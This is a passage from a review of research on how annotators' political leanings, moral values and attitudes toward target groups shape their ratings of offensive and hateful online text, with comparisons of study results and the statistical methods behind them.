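| Second | 3.53 | 3.58 | 4.37 | 3.28 |
| Third | 3.56 | 4.00 | 5.22 | 4.09 |

On these averages, the general difference between liberals and conservatives is about 0 in the first experiment, 0.3 in the second and 0.9 in the third. The effect of sympathy with the target varies less, at roughly 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8. The third experiment probably gives the best estimates because it had the most conservatives (498, compared with 196 and 130). It also used different tweets, which may be why the general difference was larger.

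In the third experiment, liberals judged the tweets more harshly than conservatives did even when the tweets mentioned no race (3.94 compared with 2.93). Liberals judged the anti-white tweets about as harshly as those that mentioned no race, and the anti-Black tweets much more harshly. Conservatives judged both kinds of racist tweet more harshly than those that mentioned no race, and were harshest about the anti-white ones.

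The evidence on conservatives is less consistent. Changing the target made no difference to their answers in the second experiment. In the first experiment, the researchers collected answers about anti-Black and anti-white tweets three months apart instead of assigning the target at random.

Most liberals in the third experiment were white, yet they were harsher about attacks on Black people, so loyalty to their own race can't explain their answers. Dawson and colleagues cite evidence that Republicans perceive more discrimination against white people than Democrats do, so each side may be reacting to the kind of racism it considers the more serious problem.

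Changing the target also changed what race participants assumed Davis was. Most thought he was Black when the tweets attacked white people and white otherwise. The questions were about Davis, not the tweets, so a participant could have found the tweets vile but forgiven a writer who was 16 when he posted them. Liberals in the second experiment also felt that the anti-Black tweets were more recent than the anti-white ones (39 compared with 52 on a scale from "very recent" to "very long ago"), although the researchers had assigned the tweets' actual age at random.

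### Adding a slogan to an ordinary tweet

Some texts offend people by showing which side the writer is on. In *Hashtags as signals of political identity*, Powell, Kim and Smaldino (2023) studied this with two American slogans. #BlackLivesMatter draws attention to injustice against Black people, especially by the police. #AllLivesMatter arose in response, ostensibly to express a colour-blind view.

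The researchers used 300 tweets: 130 from 2020 ending with each of the two hashtags, and 40 neutral ones. In early 2021, 1,244 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each read 30 tweets and judged whether each was racist, offensive, both or neither. The researchers scored the workers' politics from their choices between liberal and conservative opinions on ten topics.

Left-leaning participants were more likely to find the #AllLivesMatter tweets racist and offensive, while right-leaning participants were more likely to say this of the #BlackLivesMatter tweets. Participants' politics predicted these ratings better than their age, gender, race or religiosity did. The reversal can't be explained only by one side rating text as more offensive in general.

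However, people who use different slogans may also differ in what else they write. A program that counts positive and negative words found little difference between the two sets of tweets, but word counts can't detect an argument that only one side finds insulting. Powell and colleagues therefore randomly assigned participants to see the tweets with or without their hashtags. Without the hashtags, the relation between participants' politics and their ratings was much weaker, though it didn't disappear. The main exception was right-leaning participants' ratings of how offensive the #BlackLivesMatter tweets were. Those ratings seemed to depend mostly on the text.

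Removing a hashtag doesn't show whether the hashtag is offensive in itself or clarifies an ambiguous tweet. To separate these effects, the researchers added the hashtags to neutral tweets about topics like weather, food and traffic. These tweets have no racial meaning for a hashtag to clarify, so if people find them more racist with a hashtag, they must be reacting to the hashtag itself or to its odd placement.

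Adding #AllLivesMatter made left-leaning participants much more likely to call neutral tweets racist or offensive. Adding #BlackLivesMatter also raised their ratings, but by less. Powell and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been bothered by seeing a serious slogan attached to a trivial remark. But both slogans are out of place in a tweet about traffic, so this doesn't easily explain why #AllLivesMatter had the larger effect.

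The results for right-leaning participants were less clear. #AllLivesMatter had no detectable effect on their ratings of neutral tweets. #BlackLivesMatter made them more likely to call the tweets offensive (p = 0.028) but not significantly more likely to call them racist (p = 0.102). A Holm correction for the four tests on this group would raise the smaller p value to 0.112. The sample leaned liberal, which also made an effect among conservatives harder to detect. The evidence that conservatives react to #BlackLivesMatter therefore comes mainly from the original tweets.

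The researchers suggest that people on the right may take "Black lives matter" to mean that *only* Black lives matter, while people on the left take it to mean that Black lives matter *too*. If so, the two sides could have the same standard for racism and still disagree because they are judging different messages.

### Attacks on women, Muslim immigrants and political opponents

Insults and threats are less open to interpretation. In *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,390 people in Germany and 1,232 in the United States between February and April 2019. Each person judged eight invented social media posts, for a total of 20,976 judgments. Every post replied to someone who supported or belonged to the group under attack: women, Muslim immigrants, the political left or the political right.

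The posts contained discrimination, vilification, insults or threats, each in a moderate and an extreme form. The moderate discriminatory post about Muslims called for barring them from entering the country, and the extreme one called for deporting them. The insults ranged from calling group members dumb to calling them stupid animals, and the threats ranged from punching to killing. Respondents rated how hateful they found the posts on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows differences in the converted ratings.

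| Comparison | Difference in perceived hatefulness |
|---|---|
| Extreme threats compared with moderate discrimination | 42 points |
| Posts about Muslim immigrants compared with conservatives | 7 points |
| Posts about women compared with conservatives | 4 points |
| Left-leaning compared with right-leaning respondents | 6 points |
| Women compared with men | 3 points |

One step on the original scale equals 25 points, so the average left-right difference is about a quarter of a step. The type and severity of a post also strongly affected what people wanted done about it. Compared with moderate discrimination, respondents were 34 percentage points more likely to want the platform to act against an extreme insult and 55 percentage points more likely to want it to act against an extreme threat. They still disagreed about serious posts, as about 60% found a post saying that women should be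 punched in the face very or extremely hateful, and no more than 52% wanted the platform to delete it.

Left-leaning respondents saw more hate than right-leaning ones in posts against women, Muslim immigrants and the left, but not in posts against the right. The earlier calculation predicts this pattern if the general gap between left and right is about as large as the effect of loyalty to one's own side, because the two add together when the target is on the left and cancel out when it is on the right.

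Some of the gap could come from the choice of posts, since some conservatives support banning Muslim immigrants. Munzert and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with only insults and threats, which don't express a policy. Right-leaning respondents still saw less hate on average. This result is better evidence for a general gap, but it doesn't fully rule out loyalty, because the average covers all four targets and left-leaning respondents may sympathise more with three of them. Comparing the two sides' ratings of identical insults aimed at the left and the right would be a cleaner test.

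The researchers also tested for political loyalty by checking whether respondents shared a political identity with the target of an attack or with the attacker. People found an attack more hateful when they were on the same side as the target but not the attacker. This produced an estimated 10-point difference between left-leaning and right-leaning respondents (confidence interval 3 to 16). The bias was significant among Americans. It ran in the same direction among Germans but wasn't significant, so the evidence for political loyalty comes mostly from the United States.

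The results for gender were different. Women saw more hate than men whatever the topic, and the researchers found no sign that people favoured their own gender. A group can therefore rate text more strictly overall without being especially protective of its own members.

### What respondents read before the task

Munzert and colleagues also tested whether the introduction to the task affected the ratings. One randomly assigned group read that the government would protect victims by having hateful posts deleted and prosecuted. Another read that civil society organisations were fighting online censorship, and a third read a neutral introduction. They expected the government version to make the posts seem more hateful and the anti-censorship version to make them seem less hateful.

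Instead, both versions lowered ratings of offensiveness and hatefulness by about 2 or 3 points compared with the neutral one. Any mention of hate speech or censorship may have reminded respondents of worse posts, making the ones they were rating seem milder. The free-speech version also made Americans 7 percentage points more likely to want no action from the platform, but had no such effect in Germany.

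These shifts are up to half as large as the average left-right gap, so a few sentences of introduction could explain part of a difference between two datasets. The order of the posts also mattered. Respondents found the first post more hateful than later ones but were more willing to delete the later ones.

### Agreement between and within parties

Real comments are messier than invented posts and often attack several people at once. Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues collected 2,310 YouTube comments on news videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC for *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023). Of these comments, 1,110 covered politics in general, 600 contained the word "abortion" and 600 contained "gun". After a pilot study attracted mostly Democrats, the researchers reserved places for at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six Independents to rate each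 comment.

They took each group's majority label (offensive or not) and compared the groups using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If two groups each call half the comments offensive, they would agree on half by chance, so a kappa of 0.34 means they agree on 67%.

| Groups | General comments | Abortion | Guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Republicans | 0.34 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
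| Democrats and Independents | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Independents and Republicans | 0.39 | 0.36 | −0.03 |

Weerasooriya and colleagues conclude that annotators disagree more on sensitive issues. When rating comments about abortion, Independents agreed with Republicans about as much as they did on general comments, while Democrats agreed with neither group. On comments about guns, no two groups agreed more than chance would predict.

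A kappa near zero means that one group's label gives almost no information about the other's. If the groups were opposed, with Democrats offended by exactly the comments that Republicans accepted, kappa would be strongly negative. Party loyalty also can't easily explain why Democrats and Independents, who agreed most on general comments, stopped agreeing about guns.

The study's method may partly explain the lower agreement on gun comments. With as few as six people in a group, one person can change the majority label. The general comments also included many that nearly all of nine automatic classifiers had labelled the same way. If the gun comments included fewer of these easy cases, agreement on them would be lower even without a political divide.

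Another possibility is that members of the same party disagree with one another, which would make each party's majority label unreliable. Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, using the same YouTube annotations and 5,000 comments from a larger toxicity dataset by Kumar and colleagues (2021). The table shows agreement between individual annotators, measured within each group by Krippendorff's alpha and between the group and everyone else by a similar statistic.

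| Group | YouTube, within group | YouTube, with others | Kumar sample, within group | Kumar sample, with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.176 | 0.148 | 0.283 | 0.258 |
| Republicans | 0.139 | 0.154 | 0.185 | 0.237 |
| Independents | 0.208 | 0.178 | 0.292 | 0.266 |

Democrats and Independents agreed only slightly more with their own group than with others, and Republicans agreed slightly less with their own. An annotator's party is therefore a weak predictor of how they will label a given comment. Few of these differences are statistically significant, and the researchers warn against relying on the p values.

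Pandita and colleagues' finding that Republicans agree least with one another depends on very few people in the Kumar sample. When the researchers removed 17 annotators with low quality scores, 12 of them Republicans, agreement among Republicans rose from 0.185 to 0.307. This moved them from last place to slightly above Democrats (0.293) and Independents (0.294). Some increase was inevitable because the filter tends to keep annotators who agree with others. On the YouTube comments, Republicans stayed in last place after similar filtering.

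The party that a comment attacks isn't always the one it offends most. One YouTube comment claimed that officials would soon count abortions as covid deaths, and blamed the Democrats. It offended 66% of the Democrats who rated it, 78% of the Republicans and all of the Independents. Another comment, which proposed sending Donald Trump and his sons to Iran, offended 83% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans. Each percentage comes from only a few people, and the researchers picked these comments as examples, so the results show only that party loyalty doesn't determine every rating.

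Republicans labelled more of the general comments containing the word "fuck" as offensive (94%) than Democrats did (88%). This fits the earlier finding that conservatives object more to swearwords. Some comments without swearwords were offensive to Democrats but not to Republicans, such as one playing down covid deaths and one claiming that diversity means fewer white people.

The annotators also said whether each comment should be allowed on social media. On general topics, Democrats and Republicans would each have removed 23% of the comments their own group found offensive, and Independents 17%. Republicans would have removed a slightly larger share of the gun comments they found offensive than Democrats (26% compared with 23%), and Democrats a slightly larger share of the abortion comments (23% compared with 21%). Because these are shares of what each group found offensive, equal percentages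 don't mean the groups would remove the same number of comments.

### Guessing what offends other people

Weerasooriya and colleagues also asked annotators how offensive members of the other two political groups would find each comment. They call this "vicarious offense". For the general comments, the table uses kappa to compare how well each group's own labels and its predictions matched the other group's actual labels.

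| Group making the prediction | Group it predicted | Match using its own labels | Match using its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Republicans | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Republicans | Democrats | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Independents | Republicans | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Democrats | Independents | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Republicans | Independents | 0.39 | 0.37 |

The researchers conclude that Republicans understand other groups least and are least understood by them. But all the predictions were only about as accurate as assuming that the other group would react like one's own, with an improvement of at most 0.04 over that assumption.

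On abortion, annotators' predictions of another group's labels were sometimes less accurate than their own labels would have been. Independents' and Republicans' own labels agreed at 0.36, but Republicans' predictions for Independents agreed with Independents' actual labels at only 0.18, and Independents' predictions for Republicans agreed with Republicans' actual labels at only 0.15. Both groups seem to have misjudged how the other would differ from them. Their predictions of what Democrats would find offensive agreed with each other at 0.57, but matched what Democrats actually found offensive no better than chance. Annotators can therefore agree about what another group finds offensive and still be wrong.

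Powell and colleagues similarly asked participants how people inside and outside their social networks would react to the hashtags. Participants expected people they knew to react much as they did. When they imagined people outside their networks, the relation between politics and ratings disappeared. They apparently realised that these people might judge the hashtags differently, even if they couldn't say exactly how.

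Sap and colleagues asked whether a post could offend *anyone*. This wording may reduce the influence of an annotator's own politics, though the answers still depend on guesses about other people.

### What annotators think of the target group

People in the same party can have different opinions of the group a post attacks. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2021) tested whether these opinions predict hate speech labels. Its 857 US participants, about half Democrats and half Republicans, rated a typical member of each of eight groups: women, immigrants, Muslims, Jews, communists, liberals, African Americans and gay people. Ratings of friendliness, helpfulness and violence made up a warmth score, and a single question about intelligence measured competence.

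Participants then labelled 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each group. They used a definition of hate speech as language intended to attack a group's dignity by inciting violence or hatred. The researchers chose posts on which expert annotators had disagreed, so opinions about the groups probably influenced the labels more than they would in obvious cases.

Each additional point annotators gave a group for competence, on an eight-point scale, was associated with 3% more hate speech labels for posts about that group, or about 23% more over the full range of the scale. Someone who would label three of the seven posts as hate speech at the lowest competence rating would label about 3.7 at the highest. Warmth ratings had no significant relation to the number of labels. An analysis with the Rasch model, which estimates how readily each person applies a label, gave similar results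 for both traits.

Participants who saw a group as more competent agreed more with other people's labels for posts about it. Each additional point of perceived competence lowered their odds of disagreeing by about 25%. An annotator with a low opinion of a group may therefore apply fewer hate speech labels and also apply them to different posts than most other people would.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues can't show that changing someone's opinion of a group would change how that person labels text. Someone who rates a group as intelligent may also be less prejudiced in other ways, or more liberal. The models for these results included ratings of warmth and competence but not party, so it's unclear how much of a left-right gap such opinions could explain. Still, some apparent loyalty to a political side may come from opinions of particular groups, and members of the same party don't all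 share those opinions.

### Where each explanation fits

Ratings of insults and threats in Germany and the United States are consistent with people on the left being generally stricter than people on the right. So are American liberals' harsher reaction to derogatory tweets that mentioned no race and the finding by Solomon and colleagues that Democrats would remove more posts even when the posts attacked white people. But conservatives are at least as likely as liberals to object to swearwords.

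Annotators' sympathy for their own side, or for groups that side wants to protect, better explains the opposite reactions to the two hashtags. It also explains why Americans found attacks on political allies more hateful, and why changing the target of Davis's tweets affected liberals and conservatives differently. The evidence for this explanation is stronger among American liberals than among American conservatives, and weak in Germany.

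In the United States, the two patterns probably occur together, and sympathy probably matters more when a text's offensiveness depends on its political meaning. Most people on both sides find a threat to kill someone hateful, but a slogan can seem racist to one side and anti-racist to the other. Neither explanation fits the labels for gun comments well, because both predict some consistent relation between the parties' judgments.

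## Do the effects recur across datasets?

Most of the studies described so far used texts that researchers chose or wrote to test a particular idea, such as the same insult aimed at different groups. Dataset creators usually collect a broad mix of comments, and an effect that is clear in five hand-picked posts may disappear in such a mix. Maurer and colleagues used the same statistical method to look for effects of annotators' traits in four datasets. They found little sign that politics alone predicts ratings. But only two of the datasets include annotators' politics, and in one of those the choice of predictors may have hidden a political difference.

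### The four datasets

For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues collected comments from Twitter, Reddit and the anonymous forum 4chan between December 2019 and August 2020. US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated 20 comments each, and every comment received five ratings.

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus also relies on US Mechanical Turk workers, who rated comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Its creators used a measurement model that separates how hateful a comment is from how strict each annotator is (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026, *Rating the Raters*).

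*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) presents the POPQUORN dataset. Its annotators were recruited to match the US population in sex, age and race, and each rated 50 Reddit comments. The only international dataset comes from *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024). Its annotators lived in 21 countries but all rated comments in English.

| Dataset | Comments | Annotators | Rating | Politics and attitudes |
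|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 107,620 | 17,280 | How toxic they personally find it (five levels) | Political affiliation; views on technology and toxic comments |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 50,070 | 11,143 | Whether it is hate speech (three levels) | Ideology |
| POPQUORN | 1,500 | 262 | How offensive it is (five levels) | None |
| D3CODE | 4,554 | 4,309 | How offensive it is (five levels) | Six moral values |

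Maurer and colleagues are inconsistent about which datasets include political measures. Their summary of the data mentions politics for POPQUORN but not for Measuring Hate Speech, while their full list of variables includes ideology for Measuring Hate Speech and nothing political for POPQUORN. The full list is almost certainly right. Pei and Jurgens analysed gender, race, age and education in POPQUORN, and *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024), which reuses the dataset, mentions only one other variable, occupation. POPQUORN and D3CODE therefore can't show whether politics matters.

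### Which effects count as real

Maurer and colleagues used mixed-effects models with intercepts for annotators and items. They added annotators' traits, text features (such as word length or the number of slurs) and interactions. In an interaction, one variable's effect depends on another, as when hateful words raise older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators'.

This produces many possible effects, from 455 in POPQUORN to 1,652 in the data of Kumar and colleagues. If none of the 677 possible effects in Measuring Hate Speech were real, about 34 would still come out as significant in ordinary tests. The researchers therefore used shrinkage, a method that pulls small or uncertain estimates strongly towards zero. An effect "survived" if its 90% credible interval did not include zero. According to the model, this interval has a 90% probability of containing the true value.

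### POPQUORN: why annotator intercepts matter

POPQUORN has no political measure, but it shows how easily a trait can look important when it isn't. Pei and Jurgens used intercepts for items but not for annotators, and found significant differences by race, age and gender identity. Maurer and colleagues reproduced this analysis, then added annotator intercepts. The table shows their results for race, with Asian annotators as the comparison group. The standard error is how much an estimate would typically vary if researchers repeated the study with new people.

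| Group | Difference in rating, without and with annotator intercepts | Standard error, without and with | p value, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.18, 0.19 | 0.04, 0.16 | 0.00004, 0.24 |
| Hispanic | −0.41, −0.40 | 0.08, 0.28 | 0.0000002, 0.16 |
| White | −0.11, −0.10 | 0.04, 0.13 | 0.005, 0.46 |

The differences hardly changed, but the standard errors became about three and a half times as large. No effect remained significant.

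In an invented example, four liberals and four conservatives each rate the toxicity of 50 posts. The liberals' averages are 2.2, 2.8, 3.2 and 3.8, and the conservatives' are 2.0, 2.4, 3.0 and 3.4. The liberals rate 0.3 points higher overall (3.0 compared with 2.7), but individual averages span 1.6 points among the liberals and 1.4 among the conservatives. Replacing the strictest liberal with a second one who averages 2.2 would lower the liberal mean to 2.6 and reverse the gap.

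A model without annotator intercepts treats this as 200 independent ratings from each side. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the gap is √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.1. The gap of 0.3 is three standard errors from zero and appears highly significant (p = 0.003). A model with annotator intercepts in effect compares four people with four people, which gives a standard error of about 0.46, so the same gap could easily be due to chance.

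The size of the mistake depends on how many ratings each annotator gives:

understatement of the standard error ≈ √(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of ratings per annotator, and ρ is the share of the remaining variation that comes from stable differences between annotators. With 50 ratings per annotator, as in POPQUORN, a share of 0.24 makes the standard errors 3.6 times too small, and collecting more ratings from the same people makes the underestimate worse.

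The corrected analysis leaves open whether race has an effect, because the study had only 262 people. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between Black and Asian annotators runs from about −0.13 to 0.50, so a difference of half a point on a five-point scale is still possible.

Sap and colleagues averaged each person's ratings in one study and used annotator intercepts in the other, so their main results don't have this problem.

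In their own model of POPQUORN, Maurer and colleagues found seven surviving effects. Five were features of the text and two were interactions between a text feature and an annotator trait, so no annotator trait had a surviving effect alone. Hateful words raised ratings more among older annotators, and the relation between ratings and the number of people's names in a comment differed by gender.

### Measuring Hate Speech: ideology and age

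Of the four datasets in the analysis, Measuring Hate Speech offers the most direct test of ideology. The researchers kept only annotators who had rated at least ten comments, and only comments rated by at least three of those annotators. After they also removed missing answers, 3,556 comments (about 7% of the full corpus) and 1,385 annotators (about 12%) remained.

Ideology alone did not remain a predictor of toxicity ratings, but its interaction with age did. Older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals.

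A pattern like this can completely hide a political difference. Suppose older liberals and younger conservatives both average 1.2, while younger liberals and older conservatives both average 1.0. If the four groups are the same size, liberals and conservatives each average 1.1, so ideology alone predicts nothing, even though older liberals are stricter than older conservatives and younger liberals are more lenient than younger conservatives. A study with mostly older annotators would then find conservatives more lenient, and a study with mostly younger annotators would find them stricter.

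Ideology also interacted with the number of words that express strong surprise, such as "shockingly" or "disaster". The effect follows a curve that bends twice between the liberal and conservative ends of the scale, so it has no simple direction. Earlier research gives no reason to expect this curve, so it needs confirmation from other data.

Another effect passed a strict statistical test but was an accident of who rated which comments, which shows why caution is sensible. Hindu annotators appeared to react differently to comments with many misspellings, slang terms or non-Latin characters. When Maurer and colleagues inspected the data, they found that these comments happened to have more Hindu annotators, who tended to rate them as not hateful.

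*Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (Ostrowicki and Plisiecki, 2026) reanalysed 44,813 annotation records from the same corpus, all for comments about people of colour. It studied annotators' race, not their politics. Differences in how White annotators and annotators of colour responded to the same kinds of content explained only 1.9% of the variation that remained after the model accounted for the content itself and for average differences between the groups. White annotators' ratings were higher on average by a few hundredths of a standard deviation, whereas in the 15-post study Black annotators found anti-Black posts more offensive. But the reanalysis used no intercepts for annotators or comments, so White annotators' higher average may reflect which comments each group happened to see.

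### D3CODE: concern about harm

The D3CODE annotators answered a questionnaire about six moral values. Care is concern about physical and emotional harm to others, and purity is concern about bodily and spiritual contamination. Authority is the closest to traditionalism and includes respect for legitimate leaders and the defence of traditions. The other three are equality, loyalty and proportionality, which is the view that people should get what their effort deserves.

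Maurer and colleagues randomly split the annotators into halves and analysed each half separately. Care was the only trait that survived alone in both.

*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), an earlier analysis of the same data, estimated the direction and size of this effect by comparing annotators with the average for their own country. Offensiveness ratings were 0.14 points higher for each additional point of care, measured on a scale from 1 to 5, and 0.05 points higher for each additional point of purity. Both differences are small on a five-point rating scale. Someone two points above their country's average on care would rate comments only about 0.28 points higher. Differences between countries' average care scores did not significantly predict ratings, though 21 countries are too few for a precise estimate.

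This fits the American finding that annotators with stronger harm belief or empathy gave anti-Black posts higher ratings. Care overlaps less with the rating task than harm belief does, because the care questions are about how to treat people and don't mention offensive speech.

In the region that includes China, however, higher care scores went with slightly lower ratings. Davani and colleagues attribute this to the Chinese data, which were unusual in other ways too. Chinese annotators gave by far the lowest ratings, and more than two-thirds of them were between 30 and 50 years old.

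Care and purity helped explain why average ratings differed between regions, but authority did not. The authority result doesn't support the idea that traditional people are stricter everywhere. But traditionalism had opposite effects on Americans' ratings of swearwords and anti-Black posts, and these effects could cancel out in a general mix of comments.

About half of the surviving effects in D3CODE appeared in both halves of the annotators, even though the comments, question and recruitment were the same. Chance alone could explain why the rest appeared in only one half, though Maurer and colleagues take this as a sign that people with similar backgrounds differ from one another. If every effect were real and had a 70% probability of surviving in each half, 49% would survive in both and 42% in only one, so 54% of the effects that survived at least once would appear in both. A trait may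 therefore have the same effect in two datasets even if that effect survives in only one of them.

### Kumar and colleagues: almost no general political gap

The best evidence on how annotators' politics relate to their ratings of ordinary comments is the original analysis by Kumar and colleagues. They counted a rating of "moderately toxic" or higher as toxic and estimated how each annotator trait changed the odds of such a rating. The right-hand column of the table shows what each odds ratio would mean if the comparison group called 20% of comments toxic.

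| Trait | Compared with | Odds ratio | Share called toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion is very important | Religion is not important | 1.84 | 32% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 29% |
| Has been the target of toxic comments | Has not | 1.48 | 27% |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 | 25% |
| Conservative | Liberal | 1.02 (not significant) | 20% |
| Independent | Liberal | 0.90 | 18% |

The estimate for conservatives is precise because about 4,700 of them took part. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.99 to 1.06, so if liberals called 20% of comments toxic, conservatives would call between 19.8% and 21.0% toxic. A sample this large should have revealed a general tendency for liberals to be stricter.

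Kumar and colleagues found no significant difference between conservatives and liberals, and the mistake in the POPQUORN analysis can't explain that result. Ignoring differences between annotators produces false positives, and this finding was not a positive one. Maurer and colleagues do list the study among those without annotator intercepts, but Kumar and colleagues modelled how many comments each participant called toxic, and allowed for participants differing more than chance would predict.

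The comparison is between conservatives and liberals who are equally religious, equally likely to be parents, and similar in their views on toxic comments and who should deal with them. Without these controls, conservatives may call more comments toxic than liberals do if they are more religious. Religion was the strongest of these predictors and had a particularly large effect on whether participants tagged a toxic comment as profane or threatening. This fits the finding that traditional people object more to swearwords, although religious people may differ from others in many ways.

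Participants who found a comment at least slightly toxic also said why. Conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to call such a comment a threat (odds ratio 1.09, p = 0.001) or profane (1.04, p = 0.027), though the second result did not meet the researchers' stricter significance threshold of 0.01. The two groups were about equally likely to call it an attack on someone's identity (0.99). That category covers attacks on any group, so conservatives could have been less sensitive to attacks on Black people and more sensitive to attacks on white people or Christians without any difference in the total.

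### Predictors that repeat the rating

Political affiliation also did not survive in all three parts of this dataset that Maurer and colleagues analysed. Only two annotator characteristics did, and both came from questions about the particular comment, which asked whether it was fine to see and whether it should be allowed online. People rated a comment as less toxic if they were fine with seeing it and more toxic if they wanted it removed.

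These answers partly repeat the toxicity rating, so they aren't attitudes in the same sense as ideology or traditionalism. Participants gave them immediately after rating the same comment, and someone who finds a comment vile will usually not want to see it. Still, the answers aren't identical to the ratings, since 30% of participants never wanted any comment removed, including some who had called a comment "extremely toxic".

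Including such answers as predictors can hide the effect of politics. If a conservative and a liberal disagree about whether a comment is toxic, they will probably also disagree about whether it is fine to see. But the model compares people who gave the same answers about seeing and removing the comment, and those people are likely to agree about its toxicity whatever their politics.

The answers about individual comments probably absorbed much of the effect of religion, and they could have absorbed a political effect in the same way. In the original analysis, the estimate for people who considered religion very important was 30 standard errors from zero. Each part that Maurer and colleagues analysed contained roughly 5% of the data, which would reduce this to about seven standard errors. That would still be very strong evidence of an effect, yet the importance of religion did not survive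 alone in all three parts. The smaller sample can't easily account for that.

### How a mixed dataset can hide a real effect

Small samples and shrinkage add to the problem. Analysing 5% of a dataset makes each estimate more than four times as uncertain, and shrinkage pulls uncertain estimates most strongly towards zero. Maurer and colleagues call their approach conservative and acknowledge that some effects might have survived in the full data. Their failure to find an effect is therefore weaker evidence against it than the precise estimate from Kumar and colleagues.

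An effect confined to one type of text can also disappear in the average. Suppose conservatives rate anti-Black posts 0.4 points lower than liberals do, rate vulgar posts 0.2 points higher, and agree with liberals on all other posts. In a dataset with 5% anti-Black and 10% vulgar posts, the average political difference would be 0.05 × (−0.4) + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0, even though annotators' politics affected the ratings of 15% of the posts.

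Interactions between annotators' politics and the text can reveal such effects, but only if the model includes data on each post's type. Maurer and colleagues used lists of slurs and other hurtful words, which would miss anti-Black posts without slurs, like those in the 15-post study.

The method should do better with open abuse. The researchers reported no surviving interaction between ideology and slurs or vulgar words in Measuring Hate Speech. This is some evidence that liberals and conservatives don't react very differently to such words, at least when deciding whether a comment is hate speech.

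### Results side by side

The table compares these findings with those from earlier sections. A plus sign means that people with more of the trait gave higher ratings or applied the label more often, and a minus sign means the opposite. For Sap and colleagues, the table shows the results for offensiveness ratings.

| Study | Type of text | Predictor | Direction | Found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sap and colleagues, 15 posts | Anti-Black, no slurs | Racist beliefs | − | Yes |
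| Sap and colleagues, 571 posts | Anti-Black, some vulgar | Racist beliefs | − | Yes |
| Sap and colleagues, 15 posts | Anti-Black, no slurs | Conservative politics | − | Yes |
| Sap and colleagues, 571 posts | Anti-Black, some vulgar | Conservative politics | | No |
| Sap and colleagues, 15 posts | Anti-Black, no slurs | Free-speech belief | − | Yes |
| Sap and colleagues, 571 posts | Anti-Black, some vulgar | Free-speech belief | | No |
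| Sap and colleagues, 15 posts | Swearwords aimed at nobody | Traditionalism | + | Yes |
| Sap and colleagues, 15 posts | Swearwords aimed at nobody | Conservative politics | + | Yes |
| Sap and colleagues, 15 posts | AAE, no swearwords | Conservative politics | | No |
| Sap and colleagues, 571 posts | AAE, some vulgar | Conservative politics | + | Yes |
| Jiang and colleagues | Sexist and misogynistic forums | High RWA | + | Yes |
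| Jiang and colleagues | Sexist and misogynistic forums | High SDO | − | Yes |
| Munzert and colleagues | Attacks on four social and political groups | Right-leaning politics | − | Yes |
| Powell and colleagues | Tweets with #BlackLivesMatter | Right-leaning politics | + | Yes |
| Powell and colleagues | Tweets with #AllLivesMatter | Right-leaning politics | − | Yes |
| Kumar and colleagues | Mixed comments | Conservative rather than liberal | | No |
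| Maurer and colleagues, Measuring Hate Speech | Mixed comments | Conservative ideology alone | | No |
| Maurer and colleagues, Measuring Hate Speech | Mixed comments | Conservative ideology with age | Depends on age | Yes |
| Maurer and colleagues, D3CODE | Mixed comments | Care | + | Yes |

Annotators' politics predicts their ratings mainly when researchers analyze each type of text separately, and the direction of the effect differs between types. This pattern would be expected if politics affects how people react to particular content rather than how strict they are in general. Both studies that tested for a relation between racist beliefs and ratings of anti-Black posts found one, but the same research team ran both. The four large datasets cannot be used to check this result because none includes a comparable measure of racial attitudes.

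### Other differences between the studies

The wording of the question may explain some of the disagreement. Before their main survey, Kumar and colleagues asked separate groups what they look for when deciding whether a comment is "offensive", "hateful" or "toxic". Of those asked about "offensive" comments, 21% mentioned profanity, compared with 19% for "toxic" and 12% for "hateful". An annotator who dislikes swearwords may call a vulgar comment offensive or toxic but not hateful, so a link between traditionalism and ratings could appear in one dataset and not in another.

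Giving annotators a short definition has a limited effect. Half of the D3CODE annotators read a one-sentence definition of extremely offensive language. Regional differences were somewhat smaller among them but remained significant. The short definition in Röttger and colleagues' British experiment also had little effect.

Recruitment also differed. Kumar and colleagues advertised a survey about online content, which probably attracted fewer people with strong views on free speech or hate speech than Sap and colleagues' advertisements did. POPQUORN's sample matches the US population in sex, age and race, but may not match it in politics.

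The texts also differed in how clear-cut they were. The 15-post study used only clear examples of each type, whereas Kumar and colleagues included extra comments from the range of Perspective API scores where people disagreed most. Even so, 53% of their comments had a median rating of "not at all toxic", and liberals' and conservatives' ratings can differ little on comments that both groups consider harmless.

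Three of the four datasets come from the United States, and the fourth, D3CODE, has no political measure, so none of them shows whether ideology predicts ratings in other countries. "Liberal" and "conservative" mean different things in different countries, so an international study would need to use policy questions or party families instead of American labels.

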